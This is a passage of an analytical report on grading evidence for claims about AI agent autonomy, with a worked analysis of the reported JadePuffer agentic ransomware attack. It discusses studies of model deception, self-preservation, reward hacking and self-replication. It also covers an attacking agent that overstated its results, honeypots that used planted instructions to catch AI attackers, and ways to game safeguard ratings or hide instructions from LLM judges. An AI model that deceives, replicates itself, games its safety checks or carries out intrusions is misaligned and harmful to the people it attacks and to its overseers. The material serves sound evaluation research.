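| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | More than 24 hours | Clock time |
| C compiler | About two weeks | Clock time of a project made up of many sessions |
| OpenAI's "research intern" | A few days | Human time |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days | Clock time of a directed project |
| Finite simple groups | 24 days | Clock time of a directed project |

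None of the figures is an unattended run time or a service period. The 11-day figure doesn't show whether the researcher sent a message every hour or only once a day, but the longest gap between messages would. Clock time also doesn't show how much the agents worked in total. If "dozens" meant 36 agents working throughout, the Fermat project took up to 396 agent-days. The figures don't include a human time either. Nobody had completed a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem before, so any comparison with people would rest on an estimate.

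Both projects are strong evidence that teams of agents can complete very large tasks, because the proof checker verifies the result however the agents reached it. The checker also makes such work unusually suitable for long runs. It rejects a faulty step immediately, so an error can't go unnoticed and undermine work done days later, as a wrong entry in a firm's accounts might. People still have to check that each definition is the one mathematicians intended, because the checker accepts any definition that is logically sound. The classification project exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, so the team had to deal with problems that its source material didn't mention.

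OpenAI's claim in the table comes from its September post *Research acceleration* (2026), which announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By writing "including", OpenAI claims that the system can do some tasks of that length, but not how often it succeeds. The claim is therefore compatible with the 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI reported in November, although someone who read only the September post might have expected a much higher rate.

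### Minimum evidence for durable operation

An agent that works for a long time may have faced only good conditions. A report needs at least six things to show that the agent can keep working through bad conditions.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Start and end | Both times, who chose them and when, and the hours the agent was active |
| Interruptions | Every crash, lost connection, expired password and pause, with its length |
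| Recovery | Whether the agent, the harness or a person restored the work, and what was lost or done twice |
| Accumulated errors | Mistakes found in samples from early, middle and late in the period |
| Version changes | Dates of every change to the model, harness, tools and permissions |
| Reason for stopping | Finished, failed, ran out of budget, or stopped by a person |

Active hours matter because an agent can spend most of a service period waiting. In the study of covert persuasion, for example, the eight weeks refer to how long people had access to a chatbot rather than the time it spent persuading them. The accounts agent in the earlier example was active for 75 hours of its 90 days.

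Recovery is the item most likely to go untested in a long run, because nothing may go wrong. Zhu and Cai found that evidence on recovery was often incomplete or came only from settings that researchers could reset. Evaluators can test recovery by interrupting the agent on purpose. For example, they might stop the accounts agent halfway through a payment and check whether, after a restart, it pays the supplier once, twice or not at all. An automatic restart by the harness counts as the system's own recovery, but a restart by an engineer ends the unattended run.

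Errors can accumulate while the agent appears to be working normally. Carlini found that new features and fixes often broke parts of the compiler that had worked before. A count of completed features would have kept rising despite these failures, so rerunning the early tests at the end is a better measure. In a shop or an accounts office, a person could regularly compare the agent's records with the actual stock or bank balance.

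Version changes can split one long record into several short ones. If a firm replaces the model on day 60 of 90, it has 60 days of evidence about one system and 30 about another. The firm can still claim that its service ran for 90 days, which may be what matters to a customer, but it can't claim that either model ran that long.

The gap between demonstrations and durable operation is even larger in robotics. The survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (AEI Team, 2026) describes a level of autonomy at which a robot completes whole missions with nobody on site, recovers from routine failures and recognises when it has to stop. The team found no evidence in the literature it surveyed of sustained operation at this level across a broad and clearly validated range of conditions. Most demonstrations involved limited tasks, short deployments or controlled surroundings.

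The reason a run stops also affects the statistics. If a person ends a run after 30 hours while the agent is still working, the run shows that the agent can last *at least* 30 hours, whereas a run that fails at 30 hours shows when the agent failed. Suppose a developer makes ten runs with a 30-hour limit. Seven reach the limit, and three fail after 4, 9 and 17 hours. The agent has worked for 240 hours in total and failed three times, or about once every 80 hours. If the failure rate is constant, its chance of completing a 30-hour run is about 69%, close to the seven in ten observed. "Our agent worked for 30 hours" would be true, but it would leave out the three failures and the limit that ended the other seven runs.

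## Grading the evidence and labelling the claim

An evidence grade rates how strongly the available evidence supports one particular claim. Each claim needs its own grade, rather than one grade for a whole agent or paper, because the same experiment can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) scored a study by Lynch and colleagues that put 16 models through simulated crises. It rated the study a reasonable measure of whether models can act as agents, but a doubtful measure of self-preservation. The doubt arose because the models sometimes reasoned about their organisation's interests instead of their own, and because the scenarios left a harmful action as the only way for a model to protect its goal.

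Zhu and Cai treat A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes new materials, in the same way. In January 2026 its creators published a correction to their claims about how novel the materials were. Zhu and Cai still cite A-Lab as evidence that robots, databases and machine learning can work together in one laboratory, but no longer rely on its count of new materials.

### Older models from medicine and engineering

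Panels that write medical guidelines often use a system called GRADE to rate their certainty about a treatment's effects as high, moderate, low or very low. Panels should rate each important outcome separately (GRADE Working Group, *What is GRADE?*), so the evidence that a drug relieves pain may rate high while the evidence about its side effects rates low. Randomised trials start as high-certainty evidence and other studies of treatments start as low (*Core GRADE 4*, 2025). Panels then move the rating down or up for eight reasons. GRADE does not cover AI agents, but each reason has a rough equivalent for them.

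| Reason | Effect on the rating | Rough equivalent for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Lowers | Testers discard crashed runs that were really failures |
| Imprecision | Lowers | 3 successes in 10 runs |
| Inconsistency | Lowers | Two organisations get different scores for the same model and test |
| Indirectness | Lowers | A sandbox result supports a claim about live systems |
| Publication bias | Lowers | A developer publishes only its best runs |
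| Large effect | Raises | A model succeeds in every run where its predecessor never did |
| Dose-response | Raises | Success climbs steadily as the token budget grows |
| Opposing bias | Raises | An agent succeeds although the test made the job harder than usual |

Some of these reasons would lower the rating of much of the evidence on agents. *Core GRADE 4* warns panels to be suspicious of a body of evidence made up of small, industry-funded studies, and developers run many of the small tests of agents. The panel for the *Guidelines on diagnosis and management of gastroesophageal reflux disease* rated down evidence from small samples with wide confidence intervals. Ten runs on a cyber range are also a small sample with wide confidence intervals.

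Indirectness is the most useful of the eight for evidence about agents. Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025) advise panels to judge how likely each substantial difference between the studies and the question is to change the size of the effect. So artificiality alone is not a reason to downgrade a test. Giving a simulated company an invented name probably doesn't affect whether an agent can break into its network, but leaving out the security staff may affect it a lot.

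GRADE suits claims about rates and average effects better than claims that an agent *can* do something, which a single success can settle.

Engineers use technology readiness levels, a scale from 1 to 9 that distinguishes laboratory, relevant and operational environments. In NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, a component that works in a laboratory is at level 4. Levels 5 and 6 require a "relevant environment", and level 6 also requires a model or prototype that works there from end to end. Level 7 requires the prototype to be in an operational environment. The National Research Council's *Definitions of Technology Readiness Levels* (2008) reserves level 8 for the finished system in its final configuration, with documented test results that match the engineers' predictions. The US Government Accountability Office's summary, *Technology Readiness Levels*, places a technology at level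 9 once it has operated successfully in its intended environment as part of a product.

A cyber range is a relevant environment in this sense, and a shop with real customers is an operational one. On this scale, a technology matures before it goes into operation, but agents often go into operation first. The Stockholm café's agent would be near the top of the scale if judged only by where it operates, even though it repeatedly forgot to order bread. Level 8 also describes a technology in its final configuration, which an agent may never have if its developer keeps replacing the model. Scope, setting and reliability therefore need separate entries.

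### AgentStripes

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) rates one released version of an agent from zero to seven stripes. It checks 40 capabilities, such as whether a run has a limit on steps or spending, and whether actions with real-world effects wait for a person's approval. The stripes measure how well developers have built these safeguards and how well the evidence demonstrates them, not how well the agent does a job such as running a shop.

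The scheme is useful here because it rates each capability from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong) and separately assigns a level to the evidence for that rating.

| Evidence level | Source of the evidence | Credit | Most stripes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Documentation | 0.50 | 2 |
| E2 | Code or configuration | 0.70 | 2 |
| E3 | The developer's own runs, with integrity checks | 0.85 | 4 |
| E4 | A published test suite that anyone can rerun | 0.95 | 6 |
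| E5a | Tests in the assessor's sandbox | 1.00 | 6 |
| E5b | Tests by a party independent of developer and assessor | 1.00 | 7 |

A capability's score is its rating divided by three, multiplied by the credit for its level of evidence. A strong safeguard that appears only in the documentation scores 0.50 (3/3 × 0.50), slightly more than an adequate one visible in the code, which scores 0.47 (2/3 × 0.70). The combined score does not show this difference, so Naik and colleagues also report the ratings and evidence levels separately.

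The total score is an average weighted by how much harm a weakness could cause. It runs from 0 to 100, and every 12.5 points earns a stripe. To get more than two stripes, however, an agent must also demonstrate its main safety behaviours in actual runs, and the behaviour with the weakest evidence sets the limit. In an invented example, an agent scores 51, enough for four stripes, but gets only two because the evidence for its safety behaviours goes no further than the code. Runs are required because an approval step can be present in the code but switched off by a setting, which only a run would reveal.

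Assessors must run every scenario at least five times, and the agent must pass each time. Five passes alone are weak evidence, since an agent that fails 45% of the time would still get them about one time in twenty. The standard is stricter for hidden instructions, such as a line in a support email that tells the agent to issue a refund. Assessors must test at least 20 of these cases that the developer has not seen, which makes at least 100 runs. If those runs were independent, passing them all would put the failure rate below about 3%, but five repeats of the same trick are not independent.

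Naik and colleagues applied the scheme to 30 public agent projects using only code and documentation. Because they did not run the agents, no project could get more than two stripes, so the low levels are a result of the method rather than a finding about the projects. Seventeen projects received one stripe and one received two. The other 12 were undetermined because the language models judging them did not have the files they needed. Their results are given as ranges, such as "zero to one", which is much better than a plain zero because readers would take a zero to mean that the safeguards were missing.

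Assessors must report the stripe count with its range, the date, the versions used, the share of ratings at each evidence level, and whether the assessor was the developer, an adopter or an independent party. According to the paper, "a bare stripe count is not a result". A result lapses when the developer releases a new version, and nobody should reuse a result more than a year old without a fresh assessment.

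### Three kinds of validity

Uuk and colleagues graded research on loss of control, which they define as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer an AI system. They examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to it, and asked three questions about each study:

- *Construct validity:* does the test measure the property it claims to measure?
- *Content validity:* does it cover all the important aspects of that property?
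- *External validity:* do the findings hold in real use?

Three of the researchers answered each question with "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority answer was used. Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 combinations of study and property. On external validity, 24 received "proceed with caution" and one received "insufficient".

A study's evidence is "speculative" if any of its three scores is "insufficient". If none is insufficient and at least two are reasonable, the study makes the property "highly plausible" or "highly implausible", depending on what it found. A study can therefore earn the strongest grade without good external validity, as did one by Phuong and colleagues in which models failed tests of situational awareness (knowledge of themselves and their circumstances). This rule may be acceptable for asking whether models have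 a property at all, but it would be too generous for claims about what agents do in the real world, because a test can be precise and thorough even in an artificial setting.

The grades also rest on studies of models released up to mid-2025. Autonomous replication was graded speculative because the only two studies disagreed, with AISI's RepliBench counting against the property. Palisade's 2026 experiment, in which agents installed working copies of a model on vulnerable machines, was not included and could change that grade. Situational awareness was graded "weakly implausible", but newer models often suspect that they are being tested, which is a good reason not to use the older grade to describe current models.

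### What each kind of source can support

Zhu and Cai start from the source instead of the study design.

| Source | What it supports best | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed benchmark or systems paper | Performance with the published task, model, harness and budget | Live permissions and problems that take months to appear |
| Peer-reviewed physical experiment | Feasibility with the equipment described | Rare hazards, long unattended operation, other equipment |
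| Preprint or technical report | An early account of a design, with provisional results | Independent replication and results the researchers chose not to report |
| Technical specification | Which messages and permissions a protocol defines | Whether products follow it and agents complete their tasks |
| Company preview, system card or product page | That a system exists, how the company says it works, its own tests and the failures it admits | Complete counts of attempts, fair comparisons, durability |

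A specification is the best source on what a protocol permits, but a poor source on whether agents that use it succeed. A product page shows that a company released something, but not that it works reliably. These types of source are not intended as a ranking.

Company documents deserve more trust on some points than on others. Anthropic had no obvious reason to exaggerate how much human help its shop agents needed, so its statement about this is better evidence than a boast would be. The table has no row for news reports because Zhu and Cai excluded secondary reports that add nothing a reader can inspect. A news story that only repeats a company's claim should get the same grade as the company's document, no matter how many other stories repeat the claim.

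### How far graders agree

A published grade depends partly on who assigned it if two careful people would grade the same evidence differently. Naik and colleagues tested how consistent their grades were by having new panels of judges repeat the assessments. A second panel given the same files assigned the same level to 27 of the 30 projects. For 22 projects, they also compared panels that had judged before and after a change in how the software selected files. Those panels agreed on only 11 projects, about as many as expected by chance.

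The judges were only slightly less consistent about individual safeguards. When both panels rated the same safeguard, their ratings matched 84% of the time after the files changed, compared with 91% when the files stayed the same. The levels diverged mainly because a missing file can leave an essential safeguard unrated, which is enough to change the level. A grade should therefore come with a list of the evidence the grader saw. The figure of 27 out of 30 may make the method look better than it is, since all the judges came from one family of models and no human rated the same projects.

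The projects' levels depended more on the cut-offs than on the other scoring settings. Loosening the safety requirement by one point on the 0-to-3 scale changed the level of 13 of the 30 projects. None of 2,000 random variations of the weights, evidence credits and other settings changed the level of more than one project. The researchers set the cut-offs by their own judgement and have not yet checked them against actual harm.

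Uuk and colleagues' human raters agreed unanimously on 60% of their 75 scores. Much of this agreement could be chance, because 79% of all ratings were "proceed with caution", and three people who gave that rating at random 79% of the time would agree unanimously on about half of the scores. But the raters' disagreements were small, and only two scores had one rater choosing "reasonable" and another "insufficient".

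They also worked out how a stricter or more lenient rater might change the conclusions.

| Property | Stricter | Actual scoring | More lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Agency | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Persuasion, reward hacking, self-preservation, goal misgeneralisation | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
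| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Highly implausible | Weakly implausible | Weakly plausible |

(Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in the way training rewards a model. Goal misgeneralisation means learning an unintended goal that happened to fit the training.)

Strategic deception is the only property that stays at least weakly plausible under all three, probably because it had the most studies. The grade for situational awareness switches between implausible and plausible. A grade this sensitive should appear with its range, because a reader who saw only "weakly implausible" would not know that a slightly more lenient rater could reach the opposite conclusion.

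### A label in five parts

A short label that combines ideas from these sources could accompany any claim about an agent's autonomy. No standards body, government or company has adopted this label.

| Part | What to enter | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Component, whole task or durable operation | NASA's separation of components from complete systems |
| Setting | The kind of setting, from fixed questions to open operation, with any defenders, safeguards and starting access | Readiness levels, indirectness in GRADE, external validity |
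| Human contribution | None during the run, approvals only, corrections or choices, or not recorded | The frequency of interventions, which Zhu and Cai want every evaluation to report |
| Duration and runs | Unattended run time, and successes out of all attempts | Imprecision in GRADE, repeated trials in Zhu and Cai |
| Producer and checker | Who ran the test, who checked it and what the checker saw | The types of assessor in Naik and colleagues |

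The label is meant for claims that already specify the model, the harness and the dates. These claims also need to define "success". Zhu and Cai distinguish between attempts that an agent technically completed, attempts that also complied with policy, and attempts that somebody outside the system verified. For example, an agent that books the right flight with the wrong person's credit card has technically completed its task but has not complied with policy.

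Three results from earlier sections show how the label works.

| Part | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | GTG-1002 espionage campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whole task, starting from a foothold inside the network | Whole task | Whole task |
| Setting | Cyber range with automated protections but no defending staff; model safeguards off | Formal mathematics, where software checks every step | Open operation against about 30 real organisations |
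| Human contribution | None during the run | One researcher directed the agents | People chose targets and made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign |
| Duration and runs | Median of 15.4 hours; 12 of 12 runs | 11 days of clock time; one project | Hours at a time in two examples; a handful of organisations breached |
| Producer and checker | AISI, which did not develop the model | Anthropic; a proof checker verified the result | Anthropic, with no published outside check |

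A grader writes the claim in the same five parts and compares each part with the evidence. The part where the evidence falls furthest short sets the grade. Suppose someone claims that Astra can take over a company network while security staff defend it. The evidence matches this claim well in every part except the setting, because nobody was defending the range. A hundred more runs on the same range would give a more precise estimate of the success rate, but they would not raise the grade because they would provide no evidence about defenders.

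Under the same comparison, the other two results each have a different weakness. Humans contributed too much to the Fermat result for it to support a claim that agents can complete such a proof without direction. The espionage campaign took place in the most realistic setting of the three, but only Anthropic estimated the human share, so that estimate lacks an independent check.

### Objections to labels

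A grade hides detail. Two agents can get the same number of stripes for different reasons, and a single letter would hide even more. In an example from Zhu and Cai, one laboratory system may plan original experiments but need a person to move the samples, while another runs day and night on a fixed procedure, and no single number describes both. The five-part label therefore has no total. It still omits most of what a full report would contain, such as the elicitation details specified in STREAM, so it should refer readers to that report, not replace it. Headline writers will shorten the label anyway. If they have room for only one qualification, it should be the part that set the grade, which for Astra would be "with no one defending the network".

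Readers may also take a low grade to mean a low risk. Uuk and colleagues anticipate this, writing that their finding is "not a determination that loss-of-control risk is low", but their term "weakly plausible" sounds like an estimate of probability. They also concede that a study with positive findings in an artificial setting can get the same "speculative" label as one that found nothing. It would be clearer to use separate phrases for what the evidence suggests and how good it is, such as "the tests suggest that the model can do this, but the setting was artificial". The label should also state if there was no test.

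Regulators can act on evidence with a low grade when the danger is serious, as OpenAI did when it took early precautions over Astra, but they should not change the grade. Uuk and colleagues argue that weak evidence of a catastrophic danger is a reason to look for better evidence, through independent assessments and incident reports, and that regulators should not demand equally mature evidence for every kind of risk.

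Researchers can't responsibly test some claims about dangerous capabilities in real-world conditions. For example, nobody should release a model onto the internet to find out whether it can copy itself and evade removal. Uuk and colleagues suggest that high external validity may be out of reach for the most dangerous properties, and the missing evidence then reflects a limit on research rather than the absence of the capability. Tests can still approach that limit in stages. For agents that control physical equipment, Zhu and Cai recommend starting with simulations, then using real hardware with harmless materials, then running supervised procedures with stopping rules fixed in advance, and then introducing deliberate faults, all before the agent works unattended for longer periods.

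The label can record how far the testers got and why they stopped. "Tested on vulnerable machines in an isolated network; a more realistic test would be unsafe" is much more informative than a low grade alone. A developer could falsely claim that a test is unsafe to avoid an embarrassing result, so an outside body should confirm that the next stage would be unsafe.

Finally, developers may aim for the label instead of the quality it is supposed to measure. Uuk and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. Naik and colleagues list ways to cheat their scheme. A developer could set a step limit so high that it never takes effect, add an approval step that approves everything by default, or document safeguards that don't exist. In response, they require developers to tie their test records to the exact version of the code,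 and assessors to rerun a random sample where they can. Even a developer whose fabricated records went undetected could get no more than four stripes. Naik and colleagues have tested only some of these defences, and have not yet tried attacks that forge quotations or hide instructions to the judges in a project's files.

The five-part label would have its own loopholes. A developer could define the "whole task" so narrowly that it leaves out the difficult part, or build a person's solution into the harness before the run and then truthfully report no human help during it. An outside checker with access to the harness and the original logs could catch both, so "producer and checker" is the part of the label that most needs protecting. Some ways of earning a better label, such as running a hundred attempts instead of ten or letting an independent body read the logs, would also improve the evidence.

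## A worked example: judging a report of AI-run ransomware

Ransomware encrypts a victim's data so that an attacker can demand money for the key. In July 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig reported what it considered the first ransomware attack run from start to finish by an AI agent, and named the attacker JadePuffer. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, complained that people soon applied this name to the agent and lost sight of whoever was using it (Scholes, 2026, *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*). Here, JadePuffer means the person or group behind the attack, and "the agent" means the language model and its harness.

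### The claim as worded

Sysdig's own report, *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), described "a complete extortion operation driven end-to-end by a large language model". Two days later, the headline of The Next Web's *Researchers say an AI agent just ran a ransomware attack* (2026) added "with no human at the keyboard". Other sources also strengthened the wording. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) cited the case as an operation "performed entirely by an LLM". The OECD's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an international database of AI incidents, used the phrase "without human intervention".

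These are different claims. A model can "drive" an attack while a person approves its main steps, but "no human at the keyboard" rules that out. "Entirely" also rules out any role for the person who chose the victim. "Complete extortion operation" describes the attack's scope, and could be false even if nobody helped the agent.

Records could confirm or refute the narrower claim that nobody sent the agent information, choices or approvals between its first command and its last deletion. The report would need a separate claim about what the agent achieved in that time.

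### What the records show

The attack took place in late June and involved two machines. JadePuffer got in through an internet-facing server that ran software for building AI applications, and used it to reach the real target, a separate database server. Sysdig captured more than 600 short programs that the agent sent through the entry server. The programs show the agent searching for passwords, exploring nearby systems, taking over a service on the database server, encrypting that service's settings and deleting the originals. The agent left a ransom note, then deleted whole databases.

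Some details depend on the agent's own statements. The figure of 1,342 encrypted settings matches a count in the agent's ransom note, and Clark cites no confirmation from the victim. The agent also wrote in a code comment that it had already copied the data to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of this. The agent in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign overstated its findings, so an attacking agent's unverified statements deserve little weight.

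Clark has several reasons to think that a language model ran the attack. One is that the programs contained plain-English comments explaining each step and noting which databases were most valuable. Models write such comments by default, and human attackers rarely do. But someone who pasted in code from a chatbot would also send commented programs, so the comments are evidence that a model wrote the code but not that one decided to use it.

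Speed is better evidence. After a login failed, the agent took 31 seconds to send a 15-line program that fixed the cause, and the next login worked. A person could not have diagnosed the problem and written the program in that time, but could have approved it. The 31 seconds also cover only one step of the attack.

The most direct evidence comes from a trap that Clark described in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *JADEPUFFER* (2026). Sysdig had planted encoded paragraphs on the entry server that described a location in ordinary prose, and the attacker went to that location. An ordinary scanning program could not have worked out the location from the text. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) had used a similar approach, combining planted instructions with response times on a decoy server, and found eight possible AI agents among more than eight million hacking attempts.

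Together, these findings are strong evidence that a language model read what the attack found, wrote the programs and handled most of the steps. They do not rule out a person who watched, approved some steps or occasionally typed a hint. Sysdig could see only what reached the entry server, and Clark acknowledges that it could not see the agent's instructions or configuration.

### A live but neglected target

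According to Sysdig, the database belonged to a real organisation that was using it, so nobody could reset it afterwards. In that respect, the setting was more realistic than any cyber range. It was also an easy target, because the attack could rely on old, publicly known flaws and default passwords. Clark calls none of the techniques novel or sophisticated, and he describes no response from security staff during the attack. The case is therefore evidence about neglected systems, but provides little evidence about well-defended ones.

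The entry server was probably a decoy. Clark does not call it one, but Sysdig had planted text there and recorded what the agent did, and he writes that a stolen file landed "inside the jail", a term for an isolated area of a computer. Decoys are meant to be easy to enter, so if the server was one, breaking into it is weak evidence of skill, and the damage to the database matters much more.

The model and harness are unknown. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* reports that Sysdig found evidence of several models but does not name them. It mentions keys for services from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, but the agent was looking for these on the victim's systems, so they don't show which model ran the attack. Nobody can therefore credit the result to a particular model or use it to compare models.

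### What people supplied

Clark told CyberScoop that a human "set up and pointed the operation", provided the servers behind it and chose the victim. This help came before the run and is compatible with end-to-end autonomy, but it contradicts the claim that a model performed the attack "entirely".

A person may also have carried out the first break-in. The Next Web credits it to the agent, but Kumar (2026) writes in *JADEPUFFER*, a summary for the security company Securonix, that the agent performed many of the steps "after initial access". Clark credits the break-in to JadePuffer, the operator, and first mentions the model's own actions immediately afterwards.

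The database password is a bigger gap. The agent logged in to the database server as its administrator, but Sysdig never saw it obtain the password. Clark writes that the password's origin is unknown. CyberScoop infers that a person had obtained it in an earlier compromise, while ITPro's *It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* reports that a human found the initial credentials. An earlier compromise is plausible, but none of the accounts gives evidence for it. JadePuffer could also have bought the password, or the agent could have found it in an earlier session, since Sysdig saw the same response to planted text in sessions weeks apart.

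It also matters when the agent received the password. If it had the password from the start, that was supplied access, like the extra access in AISI's Zero Energy test, and the agent did not have to break into the database server. If somebody sent the password after the agent had started and got stuck, that was an intervention, and the claim that nobody helped is false.

On the podcast, Clark said there is "always a human behind it" and that he didn't think it mattered how the attackers start their agents. He may be right for a company defending its network, because the commands arrive just as fast either way. But how the agents are started matters a great deal to a claim about autonomy, since an operator can put a target, a password and a plan into the opening instruction.

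### How long it ran, and the return in July

Sysdig has not published the length of the whole June attack. Crystal Morin, a strategist at the company, said on the podcast that attacking and destroying the database took about 30 minutes. It is not known how much of that time was unattended. The head of another security company told ITPro that the time between the first warning and serious damage is "now measured in seconds", but the 31 seconds were how long it took to fix one login. Morin thinks half an hour is long enough for defenders with good detection to stop such an attack before it destroys everything.

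The number of attempts is also unknown. By August, Sysdig was tracking more than 100 attackers that used AI agents, and Clark said JadePuffer had done far more than most of them. Sysdig had good reason to publish its most striking case, which may be far from typical.

*JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes a second JadePuffer attack in July, through the same server, with a new program built to encrypt files, including trained AI models. When the agent failed to download the program, it wrote and revised six scripts in about five and a half minutes until it had another way to run it. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that Sysdig had not published the number of files encrypted, so the evidence shows an attempt but not how much damage it did. Clark later said on the podcast that there were no AI models on the system. The server also still had the same flaw weeks after the first attack,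 which is consistent with its being a decoy, in which case the July attack may have had no real victim.

The same operator probably carried out both attacks, which used the same contact email and came from the same network address. Sysdig had already published these details, so an imitator could have copied the email, but would have gained nothing by sending victims to somebody else's mailbox. The network address is harder to copy than the email.

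The return is weak evidence of durable operation, however, because a tool can last without an agent working continuously. The security company ZeroFox took the return as a sign that attackers with agents can build durable tools, and pointed to a development cycle of only three weeks. But Clark would not say that AI had built the new program, which was written between the attacks, and we don't know who restarted the agent. In June, the agent had also left a scheduled task on the entry server that contacted JadePuffer's server every half hour. Security specialists call this persistence, but such a task can run while the agent is switched off.

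### Who confirmed it

Every detailed account of the incident traces back to Sysdig, which sells tools for detecting attacks. Brandefense (2026), a security company's analysis, notes this reliance on one company's research and adds that, as of its mid-October update, no government agency or independent authority had confirmed the incident. WatchGuard's *JADEPUFFER* also attributes most of what is known to Sysdig, but repeats that the agent acted "without human intervention".

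An earlier claim of a "first" shows why confirmation matters. In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware in the wild. Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* reports that it was an experiment at New York University. ESET had found a sample that the researchers uploaded to a public malware service. Sysdig has much better evidence than ESET had, because it recorded commands during an attack instead of finding a file. But Sysdig has published only a selection of the 600 programs and has not named the victim, so outsiders can't check the most important parts.

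### An intrusion or an extortion?

Walton's main objection is that the model was "directed by a human operator" who was unskilled. JadePuffer let the agent encrypt a system without making sure anyone stored the key and, in Walton's view, also failed to provide a Bitcoin address for the ransom.

Walton and Clark agree that a person chose the victim and launched the attack, but disagree about how much this matters. If direction means choosing the goal, Walton is right, though the agent could still have worked autonomously afterwards. If it means guiding the agent during the attack, Walton offers no evidence that anyone did so, and Clark has no record that rules it out. The missing key slightly favours Clark on this point, because an operator who was following closely and wanted to be paid would probably have noticed that the agent hadn't arranged to keep it.

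The same mistake weakens Clark's claim of a complete extortion. He concludes that the victim could not recover the data even by paying, because the agent's program displayed the key once and did not save or send it. That conclusion may be too strong. Clark also reports that when the agent's code displayed a different secret, it appeared on JadePuffer's terminal, so the key might survive in a log on the attacker's side.

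The ransom note did contain a Bitcoin address, contrary to Scholes's summary of Walton's view. The address is a standard example in Bitcoin's documentation, but it also belongs to a working wallet, which has received about 46 bitcoin and passed every deposit on. Clark considers two explanations, that the model recalled the address from its training data or that JadePuffer gave the agent the address of a wallet JadePuffer controlled. The first seems more likely, because the second would require the attacker to own the wallet that programmers use as an example. An inexperienced person could also have copied the example by mistake. If the address was recalled or copied by mistake, a victim who paid would probably have sent the money to a stranger.

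An extortionist needs the victim to receive a demand and pay it. The records contain a demand, but no reply, negotiation or payment. The missing key alone would not have prevented a profit, since victims can pay before they learn that their data is gone. The note also gave an email address, and whoever read that mailbox could have supplied a different wallet. A person might have handled that correspondence, which Sysdig could not see.

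On Sysdig's evidence, the agent therefore completed an intrusion that destroyed data, and attempted extortion. Morin said on the podcast that ransomware used to require enough business sense to persuade victims to pay, and that now "all you need is an LLM". The June attack supports this claim for destroying data but not for making money. The July program dealt with part of the problem by locking the key so that the attacker could recover it later, but nobody has reported a payment from that attack either.

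### The completed label

| Part | The Next Web's headline | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A whole ransomware attack | Most of an intrusion, then encryption, deletion and a ransom demand; no known payment |
| Setting | Not specified | Open operation against a neglected database server, reached through a probable decoy; no known response from defenders |
| Human contribution | Nobody at the keyboard | A person chose the victim, supplied servers and launched the agent; source of the database password unknown; help during the run not recorded |
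| Duration and runs | Start to finish, no time given | About 30 minutes for the database attack; one published case, total attempts unknown; a separate attack in July |
| Producer and checker | Sysdig | Sysdig; no independent confirmation |

The grade depends on how much humans contributed. According to the headline, no one was at the keyboard, but there is no record of what JadePuffer's operators did during the attack, so that part of the claim is undecidable in Zhao's terms. The evidence that an agent carried out most of the intrusion is much stronger, and it would be a mistake to dismiss the whole report because its headline is overstated.

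Kumar avoids that exaggeration by writing that an agent "appears to have performed many tactical intrusion steps". But this leaves out how quickly the agent recovered from errors, which is one of the better-supported findings. A headline and opening as strong as the evidence allows could read:

The security company Sysdig reports that an AI agent carried out most of an attack that encrypted and deleted an organisation's databases, and that the agent fixed some of its own errors faster than a person could. A person chose the victim and set up the attack, and it is not known whether anyone helped while it ran. Nobody outside Sysdig has confirmed the account, and there is no evidence that the victim paid.

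If there is room for only one line, it should keep the qualification that a person set up the attack, as in "AI agent carried out most of a ransomware attack that a person set up, security company reports."

### Records that would change the grade

| Record | Would raise the grade | Would lower the grade |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's complete log | No message from a person after the launch | Hints, approvals or a password sent during the attack |
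| Times of all the captured programs | Steady activity throughout | Long pauses before the move to the database or before the encryption |
| The victim's database logs | Damage that matches the agent's account | Less damage than the agent reported, or commands that a person sent from elsewhere |
| The ransom mailbox | The agent negotiated with the victim | A person did, or nobody answered |
| Sysdig's full captures, read by an outside body | The same conclusions about the agent's role | Signs that a person or a fixed script did more of the work |

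Sysdig already has the times and could publish them without revealing the victim. The times could make human guidance look unlikely but could not rule it out, because a person can give an approval in a second. The agent's log could show whether a person guided it. If JadePuffer used a commercial model, the company that runs the model may have kept the prompts. Anthropic, for example, could see how the GTG-1002 attackers used Claude. If JadePuffer ran an open-weight model on its own computers, the only copy of the log may be on those computers, and investigators would have to seize it.

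More attacks like the June one would be better evidence of how reliably the agent works. But if Sysdig saw them all from the victim's side, there would be the same doubt about whether a human helped.

The same method finds a different weakness in each of three other claims.

| Claim | One-line label | Part that sets the grade |
|---|---|---|
| "AI did 80 to 90% of a spying campaign" (GTG-1002) | Whole task against real organisations; people chose targets and approved each escalation; only Anthropic estimated the shares | Producer and checker |
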